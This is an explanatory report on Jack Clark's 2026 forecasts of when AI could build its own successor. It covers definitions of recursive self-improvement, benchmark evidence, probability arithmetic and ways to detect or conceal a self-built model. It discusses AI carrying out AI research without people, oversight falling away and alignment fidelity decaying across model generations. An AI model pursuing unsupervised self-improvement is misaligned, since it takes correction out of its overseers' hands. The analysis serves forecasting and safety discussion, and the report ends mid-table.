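# Jack Clark's October 2026 change of forecast for self-improving AI, from 2028 to 2027

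## Jack Clark, Import AI and the two forecasts

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter about AI research. In 2026 he published two forecasts of when an AI system will be able to build a better AI system with no human help. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), because the new system could then build the next one, and so on. In *Import AI 455*, on 4 May, he put the chance of RSI by the end of 2028 at about 60%. In *Import AI 476*, on 12 October, Clark (2026) wrote that he now thought "full RSI" more likely to become possible in 2027, having earlier favoured 2028. He cited AI systems' striking advances in mathematics since the spring and a new test, TasteVal, which suggested that they were also getting better at AI research.

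The date matters because people still direct AI research and development (AI R&D), and their number and speed limit how fast it goes. In June 2026, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro argued in the Anthropic essay *When AI builds itself* that if AI systems took over all of this work, its pace would depend almost entirely on the supply of computing power, and people would mostly check the results. A forecast of 2027, made in mid-October 2026, puts that change somewhere between three and fifteen months away.

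### From technology reporter to Anthropic

Clark came to AI from journalism. Huxiu's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026), a profile on a Chinese business-news site, describes his career. Clark, who is from Brighton, England, took a degree in English literature and creative writing in 2009, then covered data centres and supercomputers for The Register, a British technology site. He joined Bloomberg in 2014 and turned to AI there. He printed out large numbers of research papers, charted their results, and saw that scores in very different fields were rising along similar exponential curves. In August 2016 he left for OpenAI, now the maker of ChatGPT but then less than a year old, and became its policy director. He resigned in December 2020 with Dario Amodei and several others, after a growing dispute with management over how openly to release models, and the group founded Anthropic.

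Clark is now Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit and leads the Anthropic Institute, an in-house research body. Its teams test the limits of the company's models and study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, and it has begun work on forecasting AI progress. Anthropic advertises the Institute's "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Clark is therefore better placed than most forecasters to know what the newest models can do. In May, though, he wrote that his reasoning came mainly from public papers and products already on sale, so outsiders can check most of it.

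He also has a stake in the outcome. Forbes put his fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026, according to Huxiu, and a company that sells AI models gains when investors and customers expect rapid progress. However, Clark called his May view a reluctant one, and on 17 October, five days after the second forecast, he told an audience at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok that the world should develop the technology slowly and deliberately. Clark (2026) introduced the text of that speech in *Import AI 477* by describing himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people behind it. Neither his wealth nor his openness about his role shows whether the date is right, so the forecast has to be judged on the evidence he cites.

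Import AI has more than 100,000 readers a week, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a short biography from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Most issues consist of summaries of new research, each with a paragraph headed "Why this matters", followed by a piece of science fiction. *Import AI 482*, for instance, covers software for Huawei's chips and a dataset for spotting drones, and ends with a story set in 2033. Issue 455 was instead a long essay on a single question that went through the evidence test by test. The October forecast is only a single sentence at the end of the item on TasteVal, between an item about industry in space and one about a startup's new language model.

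### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers make one in overlapping stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes.

They begin with data. Workers and software gather a huge number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a uniform format. Meanwhile, engineers write the code that will train the model. Some of it is very low-level, such as kernels, which are programs that fit operations like matrix multiplication to a particular chip. Good kernels let a company do far more training on the same hardware. Researchers also run experiments to find out whether a new data mixture or a changed setting helps, often on small models because that is much cheaper.

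The next step is the large training run, or pre-training. Over weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions of examples, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers until it has absorbed the patterns in the examples. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but few useful habits. Developers instil those habits through further training, or post-training. One common method is to train the model on specific examples of the work they want from it. Another is reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A good output may be one that people preferred or one that a computer could verify. Developers alternate this training with testing until the model meets their specifications, then build it into a product, release it and keep updating it.

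Another item in issue 476 illustrates the scale. Reflection, an American startup, pre-trained its language model Beam for four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia processors, using 23.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Reinforcement learning took another four weeks on about 10,500 processors of the same kind, with a million practice environments in coding, science and similar fields. Clark thinks Beam trails the best freely downloadable Chinese models, which are themselves behind the frontier. A failed run at the frontier is expensive, and much of the skill in AI R&D is learning enough from small experiments to avoid one.

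*When AI builds itself* divides all this work into two kinds. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the computing infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting what comes back and working out which ideas to try next. Nearly every stage contains some of each:

| Stage | Engineering | Research judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collecting, filtering and formatting examples | Deciding which data will improve the model |
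| Code | Writing training software and kernels, fixing faults | Deciding which new method or design is worth building |
| Experiments | Setting up and running them | Choosing which to run, and telling a real gain from a fluke |
| Large training run | Keeping thousands of chips working together | Deciding which small-scale findings to trust at full size |
| Further training | Building practice tasks and running the training | Deciding what to reward |
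| Testing | Running the tests and collecting scores | Working out what a score means and what to change |

People in the field call the skills in the right-hand column research taste. The work in the left-hand column takes far more hours. In issue 455 Clark described the usual course of progress as a loop in which researchers take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks, repair it, and make it bigger again. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, come only every few years. Work can also move from the right-hand column to the left. Choosing which settings to vary in an experiment was once a matter of intuition, but researchers have long since handed some of it to automated search.

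Judgement may still matter more than the share of hours spent on it suggests, because a team with superb engineers and poor judgement would run many experiments that teach it nothing. Anthropic reported that, as of June, Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else had specified, but large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

### Why forecasters rely on benchmarks

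Forecasters have no direct measure of how close AI is to building its own successor, so they mostly use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with people. SWE-bench, one of the best known, uses bug reports from real software projects. The AI system writes a change to the code and scores a point if the change fixes the bug and the project's own tests still pass.

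Many benchmarks also include a human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks. Issue 476, in which Clark brought forward his forecast for self-improving AI, opens with an example called Humanity's Sixth Sense. Its 522 questions are about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1%, and the best AI system was far behind at 53.6%.

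Benchmarks are useful to forecasters because anyone can run the same test on each new model, producing a series of dated scores to extrapolate from. Clark gave one such series in the IMF speech. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic subjects, the top score rose from 8% when the test came out in January 2025 to 67.7% in October 2026. Once models get nearly everything right, the scores stop being informative. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated, and a harder one is needed.

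Benchmarks can also overstate how well AI systems perform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between their performance in tests and in ordinary use. Some models were trained on the test questions, and many tests cover only a narrow set of tasks. Anthropic adds that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development itself, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

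The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, a news report on the May essay, noted that Clark built his case mainly on benchmark trends. Clark had anticipated this objection, writing that every benchmark has its own flaws but that the common direction of many of them persuaded him. This is a fair answer to flaws that differ from test to test, since those should partly cancel out, but a weaker one to a flaw that the tests share. Almost all of them give the AI system a problem that a person has chosen and score the answer by a method that a person has devised. Improvement across many such tests may therefore reveal little about whether AI can choose the problems.

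### The argument in four steps

Clark has not set out his reasoning for the earlier date in one place. Pieced together from issues 455 and 476, it comes to this:

1. **AI can already do most of the engineering in AI R&D.** In May Clark concluded that AI could automate vast stretches of AI engineering and perhaps all of it. His evidence was a set of benchmarks in coding, in reproducing published research and in training small models.

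2. **What was missing was creativity.** He was unsure in May how much of the research side AI could take over, because research sometimes needs new ideas and AI had shown few signs of having any. He did not regard this as fatal. An uncreative AI could probably still improve itself by the loop of enlarging and repairing, only more slowly.

3. **Mathematics and TasteVal show creativity arriving.** By October, in his view, AI systems had made tremendous progress towards mathematical breakthroughs that look creative. On TasteVal, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 did better than human experts at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them.

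4. **Full RSI therefore becomes possible sooner,** with 2027 now likelier than 2028.

If AI could improve itself without creativity, as the second step holds, then the arrival of creativity changes the speed of self-improvement and perhaps its date, but has less bearing on whether it can happen at all. Someone who thinks AI R&D requires original ideas will read the same evidence differently, because for them the whole argument depends on the third step.

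Moving from the third step to the fourth also requires an assumption, which Clark stated in the IMF speech. He called creativity one of the last frontiers of AI capability, and said that an AI system able to solve scientific problems creatively should be able to do the same in many other fields, including AI research. He had been less sure five months earlier, when he wrote in issue 455 that mathematics and computer science might be unusually suited to AI-driven invention and that success there might not carry over to other fields.

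## What it means for an AI to build its own successor

Clark has described the predicted event in several ways, some much easier to meet than others. He opened the May essay with "no-human-involved AI R&D", an AI system that could "plausibly" build its own successor by itself. Near the end he attached the same forecast to "automated AI R&D", in which a frontier model can train a successor version of itself. Three days after the essay, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he thought there would probably be a system by the end of 2028 that people could tell to "Make a better version of yourself", and it would go off and do so.

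Clark's October forecast is about "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a term he did not define. The best guide to its meaning is the essay he wrote with Favaro in June, where Anthropic contrasted full RSI with a future in which AI does most of the work but people still choose the research directions and judge the results. On that reading, "full" means that AI can do every step of AI R&D without people.

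All of these phrases concern only research and engineering. The forecast could come true even if people still made the chips, ran the power stations and paid the bills. "Train" is also narrower than "build". A model could run last year's training program on this year's larger stock of chips and produce a stronger model without help, even though people had worked out every detail of the method. "No-human-involved AI R&D" excludes that case because people did the research behind the method, but "able to autonomously train a successor" does not clearly exclude it.

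### Ability, event, improvement and acceleration

Clark's phrases run together four conditions:

- Ability: an AI system could carry out every step of making a successor if its owners let it.
- Event: an AI system has actually done this.
- Improvement: the new model is more capable than the one that made it.
- Acceleration: each round takes less time than the one before, or brings a larger gain.

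If an AI builds its own successor, that proves it has the ability, but a system can have the ability for years without anyone using it. Each model can also be better than the last without progress speeding up. Suppose the first AI-built model is 40% more capable than its maker, the next 20% more capable than that, the next 10%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Capability then levels off at about twice where it started. Progress does speed up if the gains stay the same size and each round takes less time than the last. If the first round takes six months, five rounds at a steady pace take 30 months. If each round takes only 80% as long as the one before, five rounds take about 20 months, and the time saved grows with each further round.

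Writers who speak of a runaway process or an "intelligence explosion" usually mean acceleration. In the IMF speech Clark quoted the novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 imagined progress producing ever more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". But he treats this as a separate matter from the forecast. He told Axios that an intelligence explosion is when AI systems suddenly start improving at blinding speed, and none of his dated predictions mentions speed:

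| Clark's wording | Ability | Event | Improvement | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May: could "plausibly" build its own successor | Required | Not required | Implied by "successor" | Not required |
| May: a frontier model able to train a successor | Required | Not required | Implied by "successor" | Not required |
| May: "Make a better version of yourself" | Required | Not required | Required | Not required |
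| May: an early example, probably with a smaller model | Required | Required | Implied by "successor" | Not required |
| October: "full RSI" becoming "possible" | Required | Not required | Required | Not required |

Read literally, both of Clark's main forecasts are about whether AI will be able to build its successor, and only the early example is something he expected to see done. In May, he thought a model might train its successor from start to finish "within a year or two", and he was confident of at least a proof of concept below the frontier. He expected frontier models to be harder because they cost far more and rely on the work of many skilled people.

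The October wording is stricter than the May wording in one respect, which is that the successor must be able to repeat the process. A model that could build a better model would meet the May definition, but it would fail the October one if the new model couldn't build a better one in turn. That could easily happen if the new model were better at medicine and law, for example, but no better at AI R&D, and the next improvement were harder to find.

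"Better" also has to be defined, because a successor could score higher on every test of skill and still be less faithful to what its developers wanted. Clark illustrated this in his May essay. If errors compound, a method of keeping models aligned with human intentions that is 99.9% accurate in one generation falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. The forecasts concern only capability, so a series of models that became more capable but less faithful would still count.

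### Four test cases

In the easiest case, which already happens, an AI agent (a model that can run programs and take actions by itself) trains a small model from start to finish. In issue 481 Clark described FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 tasks in which an agent receives $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing. The agent chooses a design, finds the data, writes the training code, rents the processors and submits a working model. The benchmark scores that model on examples the agent has never seen. In 28% of attempts, the agents trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one. With $200, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, gained 58.8 points on average, compared with 66.1 for a human researcher.

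The agents built separate models for narrow jobs, such as generating screenshots, and did not change themselves, so Clark was generous in presenting these results as AI learning to spend money on improving itself. None of those models could take over the agent's work, so none is a successor. The benchmark does show that an agent can go through the whole sequence of steps without a person for a few hundred dollars or less. FrontierML already provides Clark's proof of concept if he meant any small model, but not if he meant a better version of the model that made it.

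Mirendil-Base, a coding model, is a much larger undertaking. Its maker, Mirendil, is a startup that The Next Web (2026) describes as trying to build AI that does an AI researcher's job, from designing experiments to running the next round of training. In October, Mirendil announced that one researcher working with AI agents had pre-trained the model in three and a half months for less than $10 million in computing. The model has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

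Agents did more than 99% of the coding, experiment debugging and troubleshooting in Mirendil's project to pretrain a model, according to 杨 (2026) in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The researcher set the direction, checked the results and stepped in at key decisions. The project began with an empty code repository and general-purpose open-source libraries, and it used only naturally occurring public data, with no bought datasets and no text generated by other models. On seven code collections that Mirendil had kept out of the training data, the model's average score ranked second, behind Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, and ahead of several other well-known base models.

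Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, covered the project under the heading "What RSI looks like", but called it more a proof of concept than a technical breakthrough. He estimated that the same work would have taken a team of ten or more a year earlier. The one person still involved supplied the research judgement, and EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) rightly put that person in its headline. The 99% figure measures progress in reducing the number of engineers, which is a different problem from replacing the last researcher.

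Mirendil-Base falls short in two further ways. It is a base model that still needs post-training, so the agents had not yet completed the whole process. It is also not the successor of the models that built it. Mirendil says its next model "will be built partly by Mirendil models", which implies that other developers' models did the work this time. The company says it has not reached fully autonomous RSI.

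How close the project comes to recursive self-improvement depends heavily on the definition. Scientific American, reporting on the June essay, described it as AI systems designing and building their successors "with little human input". One person for three and a half months arguably fits that description. Clark's May wording allows no human input, so someone who reads the looser definition in the press could believe his forecast had come true long before it had.

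A company could own a frontier model able to do everything the last researcher does and still keep people in charge. They would approve each experiment and could veto the final training run, although the model would do as well without them. The model would be able to build its successor without people but would not have done so. This would fulfil Clark's October forecast, which used the word "possible". The opening phrase of his May forecast is ambiguous here, because "no-human-involved AI R&D" describes work that has no people in it, while the explanation he gave straight afterwards describes what a system could do.

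In the IMF speech, Clark said that companies such as Anthropic would have to decide how much oversight to apply to AI-driven research, that they would need to move extremely carefully, and that rules would probably be necessary. A company that followed this advice could have a system able to improve itself but never let it do so unsupervised, and the ability may well first appear this way. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether people were involved as a safeguard or because the system still needed them.

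The last case is a model that makes another model no better than itself, perhaps by rerunning its own training recipe on the same number of chips. That would be impressive engineering, and it might satisfy a very literal reading of "train a successor version of itself", but it would not be self-improvement. Anthropic's June essay, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), ruled out this reading by specifying that the systems would produce "more capable successors".

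If the company then uses the same recipe with ten times as many chips, the second model will probably be better than the first, but the gain comes from spending more money. This would count as progress in Clark's loop of enlarging and repairing, but it is much less clear that it would start a self-reinforcing process.

### Would it run away?

Vladimir Nesov, a long-time participant in online debates about AI risk, made that objection to the May essay. He divides Clark's forecast into the claim that AI will automate routine AI R&D and the claim that it will come up with substantial new ideas. He thinks both could come true without setting off proper recursive self-improvement, which he defines as a runaway process.

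He compares automating routine work to using a build system, the software that turns source code into a finished program. A build system saves a lot of labour, and every serious project uses one, but running it again doesn't make the program better. Similarly, an AI that automated today's methods would make new models easier to produce, but each model would still need months of training and a huge number of chips. The system would also break whenever someone tried an unusual design, and human engineers would have to fix it.

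Nesov points out that AI companies already employ thousands of people who come up with new ideas, and that this has produced fast progress but no explosion. Adding AI systems about as inventive as those people would produce more of the same. In his view, invention by AI matters mainly once it clearly exceeds what human researchers could do with the same computing power. He accepts that this could be only one or two discoveries away, but sees no way to predict when. The supply of computing power can be roughly forecast, however, and he expects it to grow more slowly than it did from 2022 to 2026.

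The best reply is that AI researchers don't need better ideas than people to change the pace, because there can be so many more of them. Clark said in the IMF speech that there is only one of him, that he took almost 40 years to produce, and that nobody can run a thousand copies of him. An AI system that equals a good researcher can be copied as soon as it exists, as long as there are chips to run it on.

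The copies do interfere with each other's work. In issue 475 Clark summarised an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that ten times as many agents working together achieve only about three to five times as much. If that pattern held at larger scales, a thousand times as many agents would achieve 27 to 125 times as much. Ord had hoped for a lower figure, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

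Nesov can answer that the copies need chips too, and so do the experiments that test their ideas. If a company had a thousand times as many proposals but the same number of processors, the main effect would be a longer queue of untested ideas. Mirendil's own view partly supports him. According to 杨, the company thinks the bottleneck in AI development is moving from skilled labour to computing power, data and researchers' judgement.

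However, good ideas can help a company do more with the chips it already has. A training method that halves the computing power an experiment needs lets the same processors run twice as many, and some of those experiments may lead to further savings. This creates a feedback loop that doesn't require superhuman researchers. It becomes a runaway process only if research effort grows at least as fast as the savings get harder to find, and nobody has established whether it would. The June essay made a more modest claim, that progress would compound even if AI never acquired good research taste, because each person could direct far more work. That is probably true, but people would still be directing the research.

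So Nesov's objection is strong against reading 2027 as the year of an intelligence explosion, but Clark did not predict that. A frontier model could gain the ability to build a better successor in 2027, as he forecast, and the next few generations could still arrive only as fast as companies install new chips.

### How anyone would know

The clearest confirmation would be a recorded demonstration. A developer would give a frontier model a fixed computing budget and one instruction, to make a better version of itself, then log every human action. The model would choose the data, invent or select the methods, run the experiments and carry out the full training, including post-training. Outside testers would compare the new model with the one that built it, using tests neither had seen.

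As a control, the developer would also need to rerun the maker's original recipe on the same budget. If the new model beat the control, the gain would have come from the AI's research rather than from extra chips. To show that the process was recursive, the new model would then have to build a better successor of its own.

One such demonstration would settle both a forecast that an AI will build its own successor and a forecast that this will become possible. If the date passes with no sign of one, the first forecast has probably failed, but that is much weaker evidence against the second. The system's owners may have had the ability and chosen not to use it, perhaps because they were unwilling to risk an enormously expensive frontier training run on an unsupervised machine just to prove a point. Adding "plausibly", as Clark did in May, loosens the test further, because the system then needs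 only to look as if it could build its successor.

Someone may also have had an AI build its own successor and kept it secret. In the June essay, Anthropic noted that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. It was discussing rival developers cheating on an agreed pause, but the point applies equally to a company with a commercial secret. The Anthropic Institute has promised to publish detailed information on how much AI tools are speeding up the company's work, which Axios took as a promise to tell the public when AI starts building itself. These figures would be valuable, but people could still be making every important decision even if the speed-up were large. A log of those decisions would be more informative, particularly if the company also tested what happened when it let the AI's choice stand.

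Instead of a full demonstration, a developer could try the experiment with a smaller, cheaper model and a lower budget. Success would be good but not conclusive evidence of ability, since methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones.

Clark seems to expect something visible, since he frames both forecasts in terms of what "we" will see. In May he said that if automated AI R&D had not appeared by the end of 2028, this would probably reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach to AI. That inference is sound only if a company that had such a system would use it and tell the public. If developers show the restraint he urged on the IMF's audience, 2028 could end without a self-built frontier model even if the technology has no such deficiency.

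## How the wording and the probabilities changed

Clark's only percentages are in the May essay. Everything he published on the subject from then until late November 2026 is in words, so the size of the October change depends on what he meant by them. In order, his statements were:

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | What would happen | When | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Essay in Import AI | An AI system could build its own successor | By the end of 2028 | 60% or more |
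| 4 May | Same essay | The same | 2027 | 30% |
| 7 May | Axios interview | An AI system makes a better version of itself when told to | By the end of 2028 | More likely than not |
| May | Oxford lecture | An AI system develops its own successor | Within two years, possibly sooner | "Could happen" |
| May | List of predictions in the same lecture | AI systems are able to design their successors | December 2028 | No odds |
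| June | Essay with Favaro | Full recursive self-improvement | No date | "Not inevitable" |
| June | BBC interview | Claude writes all of its own code | Within two years | Possible |
| August | Import AI | The singularity | Could be delayed | No odds |
| 12 October | Import AI | "Full RSI" becomes possible | 2027 | Likelier than 2028 |

### From May to September

Clark gave the main figure in his May essay as "60%+" at the start and "~60%" at the end. He was more hesitant about the 30% for 2027, introducing it with "If you had to push me". He had just explained that he did not expect the event that year because AI had not yet shown enough creativity. He didn't expect it in 2026 either. He didn't specify whether the 30% covered 2027 alone or the whole period up to the end of 2027, but with 2026 practically ruled out, both readings give the same probability.

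Clark thought a missed deadline would point to a deficiency in current methods that people would have to invent a way around. For the other 40%, he therefore seems to have had a longer and less predictable wait in mind than a forecaster who merely thought the work might overrun, who would put much of that 40% on 2029. He did not mention the deadline in October, so it is unclear whether he would now draw the same conclusion if 2027 passed without self-improving AI.

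Clark gave no new number in his interview with Axios three days later. "More likely than not" is a weaker claim than 60% but compatible with it, and Axios printed the 60% figure in the same article. Clark did tell Axios that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

The Oxford lecture is harder to reconcile with the essay. In the text of the lecture, published in *Import AI 458*, Clark said that an AI system might develop its own successor "within the next two years, and possibly sooner", meaning by about May 2028. Later in the lecture he read out a list of dated predictions, which put the ability to design a successor in December 2028, seven months after the two years are up. The two remarks don't contradict each other, because the first concerns what could happen and the second what he expected. The exact month probably means little, since the predictions are spaced five to eight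 months apart, starting in November 2026, and this one is last on the list.

Clark's statements in June drew more publicity but were less precise. The essay he wrote with Favaro for Anthropic described recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable", though possibly coming "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Its timeline ends with a stage called "Closing the loop", in which agents build and train models themselves, and dates that stage "20XX?". A month earlier, Clark had put the odds at 60% by the end of 2028. A company document has to represent more people's views than a personal newsletter does, so the missing date is poor evidence that Clark had become less confident. Discussing the essay with Axios, he said only that AI progress would speed up in the coming years.

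Clark was more specific on the BBC's Newsnight. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site that carried the BBC's report, said Claude had written 80% of its own code, and Clark said that share could reach 100% within two years. That would be mid-2028, close to his date for an AI that builds its own successor, but this forecast is about engineering, and people could still decide what the code was for even if Claude wrote all of it.

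In August he leaned the other way, describing a new study in *Import AI 467* as a "somewhat bearish signal" for anyone expecting recursive self-improvement soon and writing that "the singularity could be delayed". The researchers had given AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected the agents' work, which they found competently engineered but unoriginal. In the next item, about an OpenAI model that had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, Clark wrote that AI systems able to pose important new questions of their own felt close.

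About ten weeks before he brought the date forward, he was still publicly undecided about creativity, which he had said the date depended on. He gave no figure in August. If the study had lowered his probability for 2027 below 30%, the later rise was steeper than a comparison with May suggests.

### October and after

In October, Clark wrote, "I now think it's more likely we'll see full RSI become possible in 2027". He contrasted this with his earlier view that 2028 was more likely.

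Clark's October sentence differs from his May essay in three ways. He gave no percentage, he wrote that something would "become possible" rather than that it "happens", and he replaced a deadline, "by the end of 2028", with a single calendar year. A probability for a deadline is cumulative, covering all the time up to that date, while a probability for a calendar year covers only those twelve months. The May essay has one figure of each kind, and it is unclear from the October sentence which of them he had revised.

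He also misdated his earlier view. Just before the forecast, he quoted himself as having said "at the beginning of this year" that AI had not yet displayed creativity "in a transformative and major way". This looks like a slip, because the words come from his essay of 4 May, which he had cited in the previous sentence. A reader who takes the date at face value will think he changed his mind over nine months rather than five. The results of January to April cannot have contributed to the change, because he already knew of them when he settled on 30%. He had mentioned some of that period's work in mathematics as suggestive of creativity.

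Clark has given no new number or date since. Five days after the newsletter, in the IMF lecture, he said that humanity had "a handful of years" in which to grow wiser, but he did not name a year for self-improving AI, either there or in any issue up to number 482, in late November. In issue 481 he wrote as though it were settled that AI systems would be able to build themselves, but did not say when. The short stories at the end of several issues place a great upheaval called the Uplift around 2029, but they are fiction.

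Clark has stated other forecasts more precisely. In issue 478 he forecast that AI systems would saturate ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software from scratch, by the end of 2027. He defined saturation as a very high share of programs passing every test, and allowed for flaws in the benchmark that might keep the top score below 100%. His forecast about full RSI is far more consequential, but it has no deadline or rough criterion for success.

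### What the May figures imply

With 2026 excluded, May's 30% applies entirely to 2027. Subtracting that from 60% leaves 30% for 2028, or slightly more if the plus sign in "60%+" is counted. The remaining 40% or so is for "later or never", which was more likely than either year alone.

As a single year, 2028 was only slightly more likely than 2027, but it was the year in which the cumulative chance would pass 50%. If each year's 30 points are spread evenly across its months, at 2.5 points a month, the total reaches 50% at the end of August 2028. At the end of May 2028, when the "two years" in the Oxford lecture would end, the total is about 42%, which fits the phrase "could happen". The date on his list, December 2028, is a few months later than his percentages suggest.

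Clark also favoured 2028 in another sense. He thought that if AI had not succeeded by the end of 2027, it would have a better chance in the following twelve months than in the previous twelve. In that case, 70 of the original 100 points would be left, and 30 of those belong to 2028, so the chance for that year would become 30 in 70, or 43%. A rising chance makes sense if models keep improving.

The passing of time cannot explain the October change. Forecasters need to adjust their odds when part of the forecast period passes without the event, but Clark had given 2026 almost no chance, so an uneventful summer gave him almost no reason to adjust his. The change required new evidence, a new definition or a reassessment of the old evidence.

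### How far the forecast moved

The October sentence can be read as a comparison between two years, with 2027 now more likely than 2028. On that reading, the change in probabilities could be very small. Moving five percentage points from 2028 to 2027 would give 35% for 2027 and 25% for 2028, and the chance by the end of 2028 would stay at 60%. Moving one point, which gives 31% and 29%, would also be enough.

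The other reading is that he now thinks full RSI is more likely than not by the end of 2027. That is a much larger change, which can be measured with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The rule uses odds, the chance for something divided by the chance against it. It multiplies the old odds by a factor, which is how many times more likely the new evidence is if the forecast is going to come true than if it isn't. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7 and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, so going from 30% to 50% takes a factor of 7/3, or about 2.3. Going from 30% to 35% takes a factor of only about 1.3.

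Only the first row of this table contains Clark's own figures; the other rows are illustrations. The halfway point is the date when the cumulative chance reaches 50%, again assuming that the chance is spread evenly within each year.

| | In 2027 | In 2028 | Later or never | Halfway point | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May forecast | 30% | 30% | 40% | End of August 2028 | – |
| 2027 slightly ahead of 2028 | 35% | 25% | 40% | Early August 2028 | 1.3 |
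| Even chance by the end of 2027 | 50% | 20% | 30% | End of December 2027 | 2.3 |
| 60% by the end of 2027 | 60% | 15% | 25% | End of October 2027 | 3.5 |

Suppose that, if full RSI were coming by the end of 2027, results as impressive as those Clark cited would have had an 80% chance of appearing by this October. A factor of 1.3 then requires that they had about a 64% chance of appearing by then even if full RSI comes later or never. That is easy to accept, since the results would be only mildly surprising in that case. A factor of 2.3 requires that chance to be no more than about 34%. Anyone who accepts the larger factor has to believe that AI would probably not have produced such mathematics, or done so well on TasteVal, unless it was also within about 15 months of being able to do AI research without people.

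If the two pieces of evidence Clark cited were independent, a factor of about 1.5 from each would give a combined factor of 2.3. But both may only reflect that the newest models are better at most things, in which case the second adds less than its own factor once the first is known.

The sentence compares two years, which favours the smaller change, but two features of the May essay point to the larger one. His figures for the two years were almost level, so he had hardly any preference for 2028 to reverse. And when he wrote that he did not expect automated AI R&D in 2027, he was comparing a 30% chance with a 60% one, so by "expect" he seems to have meant a chance above one half. If he was still thinking that way in October, he put the chance by the end of 2027 above one half. This is a lot to infer from a passing remark, though, and he could easily have written the same sentence if he thought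 the chance was 45%. He has committed himself only to 2027 being more likely than 2028.

Some of the change could also come from the word "possible". Suppose the May figures were for the first time an AI actually builds its successor, and that a system capable of this would exist six months before anyone used it that way. The chance that such a system exists by the end of 2027 would then equal the chance that an AI builds its successor by the middle of 2028, which is 45% if the probability for 2028 is spread evenly across the year. With a gap of eight months it would be 50%, so the forecast would have risen from 30% to 50% without any new evidence.

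The change in wording probably isn't why the date moved, because the May wording, read literally, was already about what an AI system could do, and Clark gave mathematics and TasteVal as his reasons. But anyone who remembers the May forecast as a prediction that an AI will have built its successor would be comparing two different predictions, so the earlier date wouldn't by itself show progress.

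### "In 2027" and "by 2027"

News reports usually shorten forecasts, and leaving a few words out of this one changes the probability. In May, Axios kept both the odds and the deadline, though it dropped "plausibly" and wrote of a model fully training its successor. The title of its video interview was less precise. Lifeboat Foundation's repost of that video, *Anthropic research warns AI could build itself by 2028*, has no odds, and its title attributes to Anthropic's research what Clark had presented as a personal prediction. It also has "by 2028" where Clark had said "by the end of 2028". Many readers would take "by 2028" to mean before that year begins. Clark's figure for that was 30%, half his figure for the end of 2028.

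Coverage of the October forecast had the same problem. Patrika's *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट* (2026), published on an Indian news site three days after the newsletter, reported in Hindi that AI could become able to improve itself without human help "2027 तक", which means "by 2027" or "up to 2027". Read strictly, that means before 2027 begins, which was only eleven weeks after the newsletter. In May, Clark had given 2026 almost no chance, and nothing he wrote in October suggests that he had changed his mind.

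A more generous reading of "by 2027" is "by the end of 2027", which has almost the same probability as "in 2027" because the chance in 2026 is close to zero. But this wording drops the comparison with 2028. At 35% against 25%, self-improving AI is more likely in 2027 than in 2028, whereas "by 2027" sounds like a deadline that the forecaster expects AI to meet. Patrika did say that self-improvement was still only a possibility, but it gave no odds.

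It also described the new estimate as a full year earlier than the old one. The years named are one apart, but the forecast itself may have moved much less. If Clark meant only that 2027 had become more likely than 2028, at 35 points to 25, the halfway point came forward by less than a month. Even if he had moved his whole 60% from the end of 2028 to the end of 2027, which would take evidence that multiplied the odds by 3.5, the halfway point would have come forward by ten months.

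## The engineering work that AI can already do

Clark's first premise is that AI can already do the engineering in AI R&D. In the May essay he supported it mainly with these six tests:

| Test | What the AI system must do | What the score means | Earliest figure in the essay | Latest figure in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix a reported fault in a real software project | Share of faults fixed | About 2% (2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
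| METR time horizon | Complete self-contained software tasks | Length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time | 30 seconds (2022) | About 12 hours (2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results | Share of the hardest tasks done correctly | 21.5% (2024) | 95.5% (2025) |
| MLE-bench | Build a machine-learning system for a past Kaggle competition | Share of competitions in which it reaches medal standard | 16.9% (2024) | 64.4% (2026) |
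| PostTrainBench | Post-train a small base model | Average score of the finished models; versions made by people get 51% | – | 25–28% (2026) |
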